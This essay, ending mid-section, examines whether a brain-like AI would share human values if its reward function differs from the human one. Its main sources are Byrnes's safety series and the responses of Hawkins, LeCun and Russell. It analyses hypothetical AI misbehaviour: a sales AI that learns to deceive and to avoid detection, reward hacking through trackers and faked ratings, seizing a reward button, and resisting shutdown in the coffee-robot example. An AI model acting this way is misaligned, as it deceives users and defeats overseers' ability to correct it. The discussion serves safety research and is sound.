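# Whether a Brain-Like AI Would Share Human Values if Its Reward Function Differs from the Human One

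## Reward, learning and what it means for an AI to be brain-like

A brain-like AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that learns and plans by methods similar in their main principles to the human brain's. It can run on any hardware, and its engineers may have copied the methods from neuroscience or discovered them independently. Whether such a system would come to care about what people care about is a question in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It might not, even if it learns and plans as people do, because the brain's learning is driven by a reward function, a rule that scores what happens to the learner from moment to moment. Engineers could build the learning and planning methods without copying that rule.

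Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, set out this problem in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of fifteen posts that he still revises. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can figure things out and get things done as broadly as people can.) Byrnes holds that the human brain uses a kind of reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented for machines, with a reward function under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. A brain-like AI would also have a reward function, but its programmers could make it anything they liked.

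### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning to make sequences of decisions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the set-up as a loop. An agent, which may be an animal, a robot or a program, takes an action, receives an observation from the environment, updates its internal state and acts again. The rule that picks its actions is its policy. A reward function R(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in situation, or state, s, and the agent's task is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of those numbers.

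In Murphy's diagram of the loop, the agent computes reward internally rather than receiving it from the world. A biscuit, for example, is rewarding because a calculation in a brain circuit or a line of code takes in the taste of sugar and puts out a positive number. A different calculation could put out zero for the same taste.

Reward on its own is a short-sighted guide. Buying a train ticket brings nothing pleasant at the time. Many learners therefore also have a value function V(s), a learned estimate of how much reward is still to come from state s:

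V(s) ≈ the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and so on. The factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Evolution or a programmer supplies the reward function, whereas the value function is the learner's own estimate and can be wrong.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced a way of correcting the guess in the 1980s, under the name of temporal difference learning. After each step from a state s to the next state s′, with a reward r on the way, the learner makes this update:

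V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The bracket compares two estimates of the same quantity: the old estimate, V(s), and one made a step later, r + γV(s′). The later estimate uses slightly more information because it includes the reward that actually arrived. The difference between them is the prediction error, and the learning rate α (alpha), another number between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the newer one. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* gives the intuition that if value suddenly rises, and the learner could have predicted the rise, the earlier states were undervalued.

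Suppose a thirsty animal sees a light and then gets a drop of juice. At first it hasn't learned that juice follows the light, so V(light) = 0. The juice is a reward of 1, and α = 0.5. The trial ends with the juice, so the state after it has value 0 and the γ term is zero.

| Trial | Value of the light before | Prediction error | Value of the light after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
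| 2 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.875 |

The value gradually rises towards 1 and the error shrinks towards zero. The light itself has not changed, but the animal used to be indifferent to it and now wants it. A learner of this kind comes to favour actions that lead to states of high value, so if the animal can switch the light on by pressing a lever, it will now tend to press.

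The effect also spreads backwards to earlier cues. Suppose that after trial 2, when the light's value is 0.75, a bell begins to sound just before the light. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the first update for the bell is 0 + 0.5[0 + 0.75 − 0] = 0.375, and it happens before the juice arrives. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning. In much simplified form, a long enough chain of such links is one way a person could come to want banknotes or good marks. The chain can also weaken. If the juice stops coming, the light's value drops from 0.75 to 0.375 on the next trial.

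The prediction error has a counterpart in the brain. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts its history. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described how dopamine neurons behave in the midbrains of macaques. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons fired more when a reward, or a cue that predicted one, came unexpectedly. They fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and did not react to a fully expected reward. The bracket behaves the same way in the example of the light. It is 1 when the juice comes as a surprise, about 0 after long training, and about −1 if the experimenter then withholds the juice. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* adds that the neurons respond to each of a series of predictive cues much as they do to the reward itself, as the example of the bell and the light would suggest.

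There is also causal evidence. Rats ordinarily don't learn about a new cue when an old one already predicts the reward, but a team led by Steinberg got them to learn by stimulating their dopamine neurons. But the match is imperfect. Some dopamine neurons show quite different patterns, and in one brain region dopamine release climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the simple rule does not predict. Dudhabhate and Costa observe that the signals mostly fit the model in tasks the model can solve, and that the discrepancies appear when animals do something more complicated.

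One such complication is planning. The learner described so far can learn only from what it has experienced. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) first divides reinforcement learning methods into model-free methods, which learn values or a policy directly, and model-based methods, which learn a model of the environment and then use it to work out what to do. With a world model, an agent can predict where each plan would lead before acting, then use its value function to evaluate the predicted results and choose between plans. Someone who has never missed a flight can still foresee that missing the 9.40 bus would mean missing one, and hurry.

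Byrnes describes the brain as a model-based learner in this loose sense, without claiming that it follows any textbook. Textbook rewards usually depend on states and actions, but in his account the brain's reward signals also depend on what the animal is thinking.

### The learning and steering subsystems

To locate the reward function in the brain, Byrnes sorts brain parts by whether they learn from scratch. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of the series, he defines such a part as one whose early outputs help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's life. A neural network with random starting weights fits this definition, as does a blank flash drive. He estimates that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, chiefly the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, and he calls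 this the learning subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, works from birth, and he calls it the steering subsystem.

The genome supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates, so even a system that learns from scratch is not a blank slate. Not everything an animal learns this way comes from its surroundings. Byrnes imagines a bird born with a circuit that can judge a good song but no instructions for singing one. The bird would learn to sing by trial and error, and the song would still be innate in the everyday sense. The steering subsystem can also change with experience. In mice, one hypothalamic circuit makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it has won, but Byrnes likens that to a counter in a program, which is very different from a learned model of the world.

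Byrnes compares the contents of the steering subsystem to the "business logic" of tax software, a long list of specific rules for specific cases. For example, a cold animal gets goosebumps, a mouse runs when a dark shape expands overhead, and an underfed animal feels hungry, grows more slowly and starts to find food more rewarding. The last rule illustrates the job the subsystem is named for, sending rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. *Two subsystems*, the third post, argues that squirrels and people have broadly similar cortical learning algorithms, and that they learn such different things largely because their steering subsystems reward different things, burying nuts in squirrels and social standing in people. Byrnes admits this is oversimplified.

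*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) compares an animal's reward function with the one AlphaZero uses in chess. AlphaZero gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and all its elaborate strategy comes from that short rule. An animal's reward function has to be far longer because an animal can die in so many ways.

An innate drive is one term of the reward function, such as "pain is bad". A learned drive is a want acquired through experience, such as wanting to get out of debt or to be honest. Byrnes thinks every learned drive ultimately comes from innate drives acting together with learned content. In his view, learned and innate drives seldom correspond one to one, so we should not expect the hypothalamus to have a circuit for each emotion word. The steering subsystem has no built-in representation of debt or popularity, so some mechanism has to connect its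 fixed circuits to learned concepts.

The same behaviour can come from an innate drive or a learned one. Byrnes suspects that a brain-like AI would need an innate drive for curiosity early in training, when it knows nothing. Later, an AI trying to design a better solar cell might seek out new information because it had learned that information helps with solar cells. Someone watching it read a journal article could not tell which drive was the cause.

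The broad claim that the brain has hardwired sources of reward is much more certain than any exact map of them. Byrnes presents the division as a hypothesis, expects minor exceptions, and says he is unsure how mainstream it is. Adam Marblestone, who has worked on related ideas since 2016, argues in the magazine *Asterisk* that neuroscience supports the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". Chen and Macosko use the division to explain why the hypothalamus and brainstem hold the greatest variety of cell types, but they credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea, so they did not arrive at it independently.

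Byrnes's division of the brain into learning and steering subsystems is easily confused with the "triune brain" theory, which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan spread in the 1960s and 1970s. In that theory, evolution added three layers in turn: a reptilian brain, a limbic system for emotion, and finally the neocortex, the home of reason. This history is wrong, because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all three layers. Byrnes acknowledges a resemblance, but he divides the brain by what each part computes, not by when it evolved. He also groups the parts differently. MacLean's reptilian layer included the basal ganglia, most of which Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem, and MacLean's limbic layer included the hypothalamus, which is central to the steering subsystem. Both subsystems are ancient, and even fruit flies seem to have a version of each.

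The two theories also disagree about the origin of motives such as compassion. Chen and Macosko count compassion, social bonding and curiosity among the innate drives of the steering subsystem, along with thirst and pain. They don't separate compassion from hunger and lust by placing it in the new brain and them in the old one. If they are right, even a perfect copy of the cortex would not be enough to reproduce compassion.

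### Degrees of likeness to the brain

People call AI systems brain-like for different reasons. Sometimes they mean only that a system's internal representations resemble the brain's. For example, a network trained to label photographs may group them in a way that corresponds to activity in the visual cortex of someone looking at the same pictures. This similarity concerns how the network encodes what it sees, and a system can have it without having a reward function. Language models could also have brain-like representations even though, as Marblestone remarks, their transformer architecture owes little to the brain.

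Having a learning algorithm similar to the brain's is a much stronger likeness, and it is what makes an AI brain-like in Byrnes's sense. Such a system builds a world model, learns a value function, plans with both, and keeps learning while in use. The definition doesn't specify a reward function, so a machine that pursued only a higher bank balance could satisfy it.

Engineers might pair the brain-like algorithm with a reward function modelled on the human steering subsystem, including the social instincts, which are the innate drives behind feelings such as sympathy, guilt, pride and a sense of fairness. The resulting AI would start out roughly as an infant does, without anyone's memories or convictions, and how it turned out would depend partly on its upbringing.

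Full emulation of a particular brain would reproduce that person's learning algorithm and drives, along with the changes that decades of experience had made to the connections between their neurons. An accurate copy would begin with the person's values for the same reasons the person has them, and its reward function would be the same as theirs.

Arguments about brain-like AI go wrong when they use "brain-like" in more than one sense. Evidence that an AI represents the world as the brain does is not evidence that it has the same drives, and a reassurance that holds for a brain emulation may fail completely for a system that shares only the brain's learning algorithm.

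### What it means to share values

"Sharing human values" also needs a careful definition. People disagree with one another, so no AI could share all of their values, and the question is whether it would share the widely held ones, such as that the suffering of others is bad or that a promise counts for something. Even with these, an AI could understand a value without being moved by it, or act on it without either.

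An AI's understanding of a value is part of its world model. An AI that understands fairness can predict which division of a cake people will call unfair, and explain why. Whether the AI is moved by fairness depends on its value function. If it is, it counts a plan's unfairness against the plan without needing a further reason. An AI acts on a value when it behaves as the value requires, whatever its motive.

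A person can understand a value without being motivated by it. Byrnes says that high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known well, can correctly answer quiz questions about honour and justice but have no motivation to be honourable or just. People can also behave well without a moral motive. A shopkeeper may give the right change only because cheats lose customers. Byrnes does not count good behaviour of this sort, such as behaving ethically to win allies, as a desire to be ethical. In other cases, people have a moral motive but don't act on it. Many feel real distress at how farms treat pigs but order bacon anyway, because another drive outweighs the distress.

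Researchers can test what an agent understands by examining it and how it behaves by observing it, at least in the situations they think to set up. It is harder to establish whether a value motivates the agent, because the evidence appears mainly when decent behaviour no longer benefits it. Instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means, such as resources and survival, makes this a practical problem. An AI that wanted only a larger bank balance and an AI that wanted only better solar cells would both do better with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch them off. People's goodwill is often useful too, so an AI with almost any reward function could have reason to treat them well for as long as it needed them.

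## The view that a different reward function gives different values

Byrnes thinks that a brain-like AI won't care about people unless something in its design makes it care, and that a brain-like learning algorithm is not enough. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, restates the case he first made in 2022. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, which he published in February 2026, extends it to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. He doesn't number his premises, but they come to roughly this:

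1. A brain-like AI has a reward function, and its programmers can write whatever they like in it.
2. Everything such an AI wants comes directly or indirectly from its reward function. The same goes for people, including their compassion and their wish for justice.
3. In people, caring about others depends on particular innate drives, the social instincts, and an AI could be highly intelligent without them.
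4. Unless something changes, developers will leave the social instincts out and put in drives that no animal has.
5. A very capable AI of this kind gets things done by searching for whatever actions bring about the future it wants. The search will override people's interests unless something in the AI's wants prevents it.

He concludes that a powerful brain-like AI will, by default, be indifferent to human welfare and will treat people well only while it pays.

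The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that all wants come from reward. If an AI could acquire compassion from another source, it wouldn't matter much that its programmers had left it out. The other premises are less doubtful or less central. Any reinforcement learner has a reward function. The claim about developers is a forecast that they could choose to prove wrong. The claim about ruthless search concerns how much harm an indifferent AI would do, not whether the AI would be indifferent.

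Byrnes defends the second premise partly with MuZero, a game-playing program from 2019 that learns a model and plans with it. If its programmers set the reward to zero in every situation, he says, it would make random moves forever and would never start fighting for justice. That seems right, but it shows only that a learner with no reward develops no goals. An AI rewarded for curiosity and money would develop many goals, and the MuZero example doesn't settle whether compassion could indirectly become one of them. Byrnes also points out that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, just as they have for aggression. This is good evidence that animals have innate social drives, but it doesn't rule out other ways of becoming kind.

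Reward shapes an agent's wants only indirectly. It trains the value function, which judges plans, so the agent's wants can drift away from what its reward function scores highly. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives the example of someone who refuses an addictive drug. Taking it would produce a lot of reward, but the person has never taken it, so their value function still rates taking it as a bad plan. Some people alter their own rewards, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. AI researchers call this kind of drift goal misgeneralization. Because of it, two AIs with the same reward function could end up wanting different things, and even an exact copy of the human reward function wouldn't guarantee human values.

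In *Response to nostalgebraist*, Byrnes (2024) argues that if nothing in an AI's code or training would tend to make it kind for kindness's own sake, it won't be. He rejects the idea that training picks an AI's values at random from all possible values, and he admits that the "if" in his own claim is a very big one. An opponent can accept the conditional and still argue that something in the training will make the AI kind for kindness's own sake.

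### Three kinds of innate drive

*Two subsystems* predicts what developers will put in the reward function by sorting innate drives into three kinds: those an AI needs to become intelligent, other human drives, and those no animal has.

Curiosity is the main example of a drive needed for intelligence. Reinforcement learners long struggled with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, and a form of curiosity helped them get through it. But curiosity alone could be aimless. Byrnes imagines an AI that forever finds deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and never takes an interest in people or technology. He therefore suspects that an AI would also need an innate drive to pay attention to human speech and activity, much as newborn babies seem drawn to faces. Programmers could build such a drive fairly easily, since software can already tell speech from other sounds. It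 would only make the AI pay attention to people, which the AI could do without caring about them.

The other human drives include hunger, pain, disgust, awe, fear of spiders and, most importantly, the social instincts. Byrnes thinks an AI could be intelligent without the social instincts because people whose social instincts differ greatly, including high-functioning sociopaths, can all be intelligent. He even questions whether these instincts help, but his support for this is weak, because it rests on a guess that people with typical social instincts are slightly under-represented among the most brilliant scientists.

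People who share Byrnes's general picture of the brain still disagree about how many separate drives it contains. *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2022) describes Byrnes's differences with Cannell, a blogger and startup founder, and includes Cannell's replies. Cannell thinks that children learn to want status because they have a general drive to gain control over their surroundings and soon discover that what their parents believe affects nearly everything. Byrnes thinks the drive for status is innate. He expects the social instincts to consist of something like 30 innate reactions, and suspects that Cannell would say about five. But Cannell also thinks that human altruism probably depends on innate social instincts, so even his shorter list would include the drives most relevant to whether an AI would share human values.

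A programmer could give an AI any drive they can write down, including drives that no animal has. Byrnes's main example is a drive to increase the balance of a particular bank account, which evolution did not build into the brainstem. He says that any machine learning researcher asked to build an AI that makes money by reinforcement learning would put the bank balance in the reward function. He thinks this design would work while the AI knew only ordinary ways to earn money, but would fail once the AI was competent enough to raise the balance in other ways, such as borrowing money or hacking into the bank's website. The AI would be rewarded for these too, because the reward function measures only the balance.

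Some invented drives might be good, such as a drive to do whatever one's supervisor wants, and Byrnes expects that there are others that would make AI safer. But nobody knows how to write any of these drives in code.

### What developers would put in

Byrnes expects developers to include the drives needed for intelligence because the AI won't work without them. He also expects them to add invented drives, such as a drive to increase a bank balance, because these are obvious, easy to program and good at producing the results that win customers, publications and promotions. But he thinks developers will leave out the social instincts until powerful AI is already running, which may be too late. Nobody knows how the brain implements these instincts, finding out could be a large research project, and an AI can beat benchmarks without them.

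Proposals by leading researchers offer some evidence for this forecast. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo at the AI company DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, the co-inventor of temporal difference learning, expect a new generation of AI agents to learn mostly from experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose drawing the rewards from quantities that the world already supplies, such as profit, sales, exam results, "likes" and energy consumption. They also list hunger, pleasure and pain, but not sympathy or guilt.

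Silver and Sutton propose a reward that changes with user feedback. If a user asked for help getting fit, for example, a neural network would turn that request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust it over time according to the user's satisfaction. Byrnes replies that an AI could score well on steps by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, and well on satisfaction by forcing the user to report it. He argues that choosing cleverly among reward functions won't help if every one available to the network has a flaw like this. He supports that premise with examples but hasn't proved it. While people can still correct the AI, they would presumably catch many such tricks through feedback.

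Byrnes accepts that, for now, developers can correct a misbehaving agent by switching it off, changing the reward function or the training, and trying again. He expects this to keep working for some time, which is part of his worry, because companies can make a lot of money from agents without ever learning how to make them kind. The method fails when an agent can foresee that its developers may switch it off or edit it, and can plan around that as it would around any other obstacle.

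A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 post doubted that developers could build very capable AI without first learning to specify what they want, because an AI that games its reward will also write code that passes tests but doesn't run properly, or papers that look good but are wrong. Byrnes replied that developers could use a reward button. In his example, the developer tells the AI to earn a billion dollars and presses the button only after the money has arrived and the lawyers have checked it. An AI able to learn from such rare rewards would have to do the job properly, but it would still want the button pressed, and would have reason to seize the button once it could. This is a good answer for tasks whose results people can eventually check. It also means that commercial pressure would push developers to make AI reliable at earning rewards, and that they could do so without making it care about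 anyone.

Still, the forecast is about choices that people haven't made yet, and Byrnes is trying to prevent it from coming true. His 2026 revision adds reward function design to the research programmes he recommends and gives it a priority of four stars out of five.

### A thousand reward functions

Byrnes and Cannell agree that there may be only one practical way to build a general intelligence, in which case future AI would resemble the brain even if nobody copied it. Engineers sometimes reinvent what evolution has already produced, and temporal difference learning is arguably an example. This could suggest that the resulting minds would resemble human ones too.

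Byrnes distinguishes a learning algorithm from what it becomes after learning. In his post on Cannell, he writes that one brain-like algorithm with 1,000 different reward functions can lead to 1,000 wildly different sets of desires and intuitions about what is good. The number is illustrative, since nobody has run the experiment, and he doesn't claim that the values must differ. Some changes to a reward function, such as multiplying every reward by ten, leave an agent's choices the same. But his general point doesn't require all 1,000 results to be unique. If human-like concern for others requires particular drives, most reward functions written for other purposes will lack them.

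He adds that the thousand AIs might all behave alike for a while because of instrumental convergence. His 2026 revision limits this claim, because the convergence comes from preferences about how the world will be weeks, months or years ahead, when investments in power and money have had time to yield results. People have a mixture of such preferences and others, and he thinks a brain-like AI might too. AIs that plan far ahead should therefore resemble each other most, and they could also do the most damage if someone misjudged them.

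### An honest sale and a deceptive one

A small example shows how the same learner can behave well or badly depending on one term of its reward function. Suppose that a brain-like AI sells things. An honest sale earns it 5 units of reward and leaves the customer better off by 2. A deceptive sale earns 8 and leaves the customer worse off by 4. The reward function also has a sympathy term, which is the change in the customer's welfare multiplied by a weight w. The totals are:

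Honest sale: 5 + 2w

Deceptive sale: 8 − 4w

Deception scores higher when 8 − 4w is greater than 5 + 2w, so the AI deceives whenever w is below 0.5.

| Weight on sympathy (w) | Honest sale | Deceptive sale | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | Deceives |
| 0.25 | 5.5 | 7 | Deceives |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | Either |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | Sells honestly |

All four AIs have the same learning algorithm and the same understanding of customers. The AI with w = 0 knows as well as the others that the deceptive sale does harm, and it can use that knowledge to choose a more convincing lie.

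Suppose the firm checks some of the sales and fines the AI 10 units for every deception it catches. If it catches 40 per cent, a deceptive sale is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average to the AI without sympathy, less than the 5 it gets for honesty. It therefore sells honestly, as does the AI with w = 1, and an observer would see no difference between them. If the firm then cuts its checks and catches only 10 per cent, a deceptive sale is worth 7 on average to the first AI, so it deceives again. The second sells honestly even if nobody checks. The first AI is fined only when it is caught, so it learns to avoid detection. This is an example of Byrnes's warning in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that a rule against lying can turn into a rule against getting caught.

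A little sympathy may not be enough to keep the AI honest. With w = 0.6 the AI is honest in this example, but if the deceptive sale earned 9, the threshold would rise to about 0.67 and the same AI would start to deceive. The calculation also assumes that the reward function can measure a customer's welfare, which is hard to do. A programmer might use star ratings instead, and the AI could then earn its "sympathy" reward by faking them.

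An AI without sympathy might learn to be honest by itself, because pleased customers come back. If each one brings later sales worth 4, and customers who have been cheated never return, honesty is worth 9 and deception 8 even when w = 0. The value function will come to rate a pleased customer highly, much as the thirsty animal came to value the light that preceded the juice. The AI might then be honest at first even with a tourist who will never return. But pleased tourists bring no further sales, so each one produces a negative prediction error. An AI that keeps learning while in use will gradually learn to tell tourists from regulars, and cheat the tourists. Byrnes likewise says that gaining from cooperation in 95 per cent of situations won't make an agent cooperate in the other 5 per cent.

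That outcome is likely in this example but not certain in general. The person who refuses the addictive drug keeps a learned preference by avoiding the experience that would overturn it. An AI that had somehow come to value its customers might protect that value in a similar way.

### The objection from moral realism

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. If it is correct, a brain-like AI might discover moral truths much as it discovers mathematical ones, and then be motivated by them. Its reward function might start this process but wouldn't determine what the AI ended up caring about.

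An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit makes this idea more plausible. He imagined a man who cares about his own pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about any that will happen on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about what agony is like, yet he seems to be making a mistake, and we could expect him to stop if he thought clearly enough about it. A realist can say the same of an AI that would sacrifice anything for a bank balance. The realist only has to show that good reasoners would see the error, not that every possible mind would, and developers are trying to build good reasoners.

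Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety and philosophy, pressed Byrnes on this in the comments on *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes had written that people doing ethics combine their ability to observe and reason, which supplies every "is", with their social and moral instincts, which supply every "ought". He added that an AI with both could do the same. Dai thought this approach bet the future on one theory of what morality is. When Byrnes said he didn't see how, Dai replied that if moral realism is true, the important thing is whether an AI can eventually find objective moral truths and be motivated by them, regardless of the instincts it starts with.

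Dai, who was not arguing for realism, wanted developers either to wait until philosophers have settled whether it is true or to find a plan that works either way. Dai also doubted that a brain-like AI would automatically be good at philosophy. Nobody understands very well how people do philosophy, and developers might just assume that a brain-like AI would have the ability. Even a convinced realist would therefore have reason to worry, because the AI might lack the skill that the realist is relying on.

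Byrnes replies to the realist that knowing what is ethical need not make anyone want to do it. In *Two subsystems*, he imagines someone telling you that you really ought to put pebbles in your ears. When you ask why, they say only that your ears have no pebbles in them and should. However long you talk, you won't do it unless the conversation gets to something you already care about. His 2025 post makes a similar point with a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. You learn what Ahmed wants and what queuing gets him, but this gives you a reason to join the queue only if you like ice cream or want to fit in. Byrnes firmly opposes moral realism, but he says this reply doesn't depend on his being right about that.

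Many moral realists think a person could know moral truths and still not be motivated by them. These realists, called externalists, have no reason to disagree with Byrnes here. His argument has to answer internalists, who hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has, if rational, at least some motive not to do it. The pebble example won't persuade them, because they can reply that a rational person stops asking why once the answer is "because it's wrong."

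Byrnes also appeals to Hume's law, the principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. He argues that a brain that only predicts its senses will only ever arrive at an "is". But a realist can accept Hume's law and say that we grasp basic moral truths directly, without deriving them from facts about the senses. Byrnes needs a different claim, also associated with Hume, that belief alone never moves anyone to act, and the internalist denies this. Sociopaths who can say what is honourable and don't care look like a counterexample to internalism, but the internalist can say that they are repeating what other people call honourable and are not making moral judgements of their own.

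This reply saves internalism, but internalism then no longer works as a reassurance about AI. If someone can know everything that other people call right and wrong, and predict their judgements perfectly, without making a moral judgement, then an AI could too. Intelligence can be relied on to bring this kind of knowledge, but it might not motivate the AI, and intelligence might not bring the kind that does.

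The design of a brain-like AI gives Byrnes some further support. A new belief changes what such an AI expects each plan to lead to, but its value function still determines which plan it chooses. The belief that a plan is wrong counts against the plan only if the value function already gives wrongness a negative value, and this kind of AI learns its value function from reward. The internalist can point out that arguments do change what people want. For example, some people give up meat after reading a philosopher. But most of them already disliked suffering, and the argument may have worked by making them aware of more of it. A counterexample to Byrnes's view would be an argument that persuaded someone with no relevant prior concern, and such cases are hard to find.

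Even if moral truths exist and would motivate any good reasoner, they might not match what people value. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped our moral beliefs to help our ancestors reproduce, which gives us reason to doubt them. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such arguments raise problems even for stating what alignment should aim at. An AI that found the moral truth might conclude that humanity had been badly wrong about something important, in which case it wouldn't share human values.

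The hope therefore requires that moral truths exist, that the AI would find them, that they would motivate it, and that they resemble what people care about. Someone who thought each of these four claims 70 per cent likely, given the ones before it, would put the probability of all four at about 24 per cent. Dai's word "eventually" also raises a worry about timing, since an AI could do a great deal of harm before it finished thinking.

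A related hope doesn't depend on moral truth. The blogger nostalgebraist finds it hard to imagine superhumanly intelligent beings that never notice how much they lose by constantly undercutting one another. Byrnes agrees that they would notice, but he denies that they would need to become kind. Companies that don't care about each other's profits cooperate every day by using contracts, escrow and audited accounts. He concedes that real goodwill has advantages, at least because the parties don't need lawyers whenever something changes. But very capable AIs might write excellent contracts, or even design a joint successor and willingly give it all their resources. People, however, might have nothing to offer that would make a contract with them worthwhile to the AIs.

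Moral realists may have their own reason to want human drives in an AI. If anyone has ever found a moral truth, it was a person with the usual social instincts, and nobody knows whether a reasoner without those instincts would do as well. Realists could also accept the argument Byrnes made to Dai, that if human reasoning and human instincts together can lead somewhere good in people, they can do so in an AI that has both.

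## The view that leaving out human drives makes the AI safe

Some people accept that a brain-like AI would lack human drives unless engineers added them, and find this reassuring because an AI without compassion would also lack greed, lust and ambition, which lie behind much of the harm people do to each other. Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the research company Numenta, and Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and Turing Award winner, hold different versions of this view. Both want to build machines on principles found in the brain.

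### Hawkins's map

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins divides the brain into a new part, the neocortex, and an old part, which is everything else. He credits the neocortex with vision, language, mathematics and engineering. His terms are close to those of the triune brain theory, but his division resembles the one between learning and steering subsystems. Byrnes says that Hawkins's writings helped lead him to that distinction.

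In Hawkins's account, the neocortex learns a model of the world that works like a map. People can use a map for good or ill, but "a map has no motivations on its own." A person's motivations come from the old brain. In his example, the old brain is hungry, and the neocortex recalls two places with food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. It presents both without preferring either. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so it releases chemicals that stop the plan to cross the field. A neocortex by itself would know about the food and the tigers but would not act on that knowledge.

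If intelligence is all in the neocortex, engineers can copy that and leave out greed and self-preservation. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, an account of Hawkins's 2021 conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, Hawkins accepted some risk but denied that it was existential, because machines would copy only the neocortex. In his book, he adds that a disaster is unlikely because a machine would have to accept its first request and ignore all later ones, and also seize enough of the world's resources that nobody could stop it, both of which he considers improbable.

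Byrnes agrees that a cortex alone would have no goals, but he objects in *Two subsystems* that a cortex alone "was never the plan". Hawkins himself remarks that nobody would want to send robot builders to Mars and find them lying in the sun all day. A useful machine needs a replacement for the old brain, and whether the machine is safe depends on that replacement. In *My "Thousand Brains" book review*, a discussion on Numenta's forum, Byrnes asked what code people would write to make a machine want to follow properly issued FBI commands in letter and spirit, if a tenth of its processing power were set aside for motivation.

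The code is hard to write because a simple motivation system, like the brain's steering subsystem, would contain no information about Mars colonies, let alone about why building one might require a lubricant. One reader suggested to Byrnes that a neural network could do the judging, since a network trained only to recognize patterns needs no motives. Byrnes was open to this, but he didn't know what examples to train it on.

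Hawkins also expects designers to add safety features, which he compares to a car's automatic emergency braking. Byrnes would add them too. But unlike a car, an intelligent machine with a reason to copy itself would look for ways around a module that blocked copying, so the module would be reliable only if the machine also wanted it to work.

Hawkins's hopes for humanity are also hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that the neocortex's model has no goals or values by itself. Late in the book he writes that "we", meaning the model of ourselves in the neocortex, can imagine a better future but are trapped in a body largely controlled by "an ignorant brute, the old brain." As Byrnes points out, a model without goals can't aspire to anything. Byrnes suspects that Hawkins is placing the motives people are proud of, such as wanting to understand the universe, in the cortex, and the ones they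 disown, such as hunger and lust, in the brainstem. Byrnes thinks both kinds ultimately come from the steering subsystem.

Hawkins could reply that the neocortex learned from the old brain's rewards to want a better future, and that this learned desire now opposes the old brain. That would remove the contradiction. But then a machine's artificial cortex could also learn desires that oppose the motivation system its designers gave it, and the designers could no longer rely on the cortex being only a map.

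### Evolution and the urge to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador put more weight on evolution in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019). They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance because the two went together in our history. Our ancestors were often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals dominate and so reproduce. But intelligence, they say, doesn't produce the drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Natural selection built survival instincts into even the simplest organisms, but AI has not been through natural selection, so its intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it."

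Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and only the males compete. Males and females of the same species are presumably about equally intelligent, so something other than intelligence must explain the difference, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone.

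This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a love of power. It supports Byrnes's position just as well, because it suggests that social motives depend on particular biological machinery. If intelligence alone won't make an AI domineering, it won't make one cooperative like a female elephant either. Whether an AI with no love of power could still find power useful remains an open question.

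### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made that objection when LeCun shared the article online. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell pointed out that the robot's best policy is to press the button, even though nobody gave it hatred or a survival instinct.

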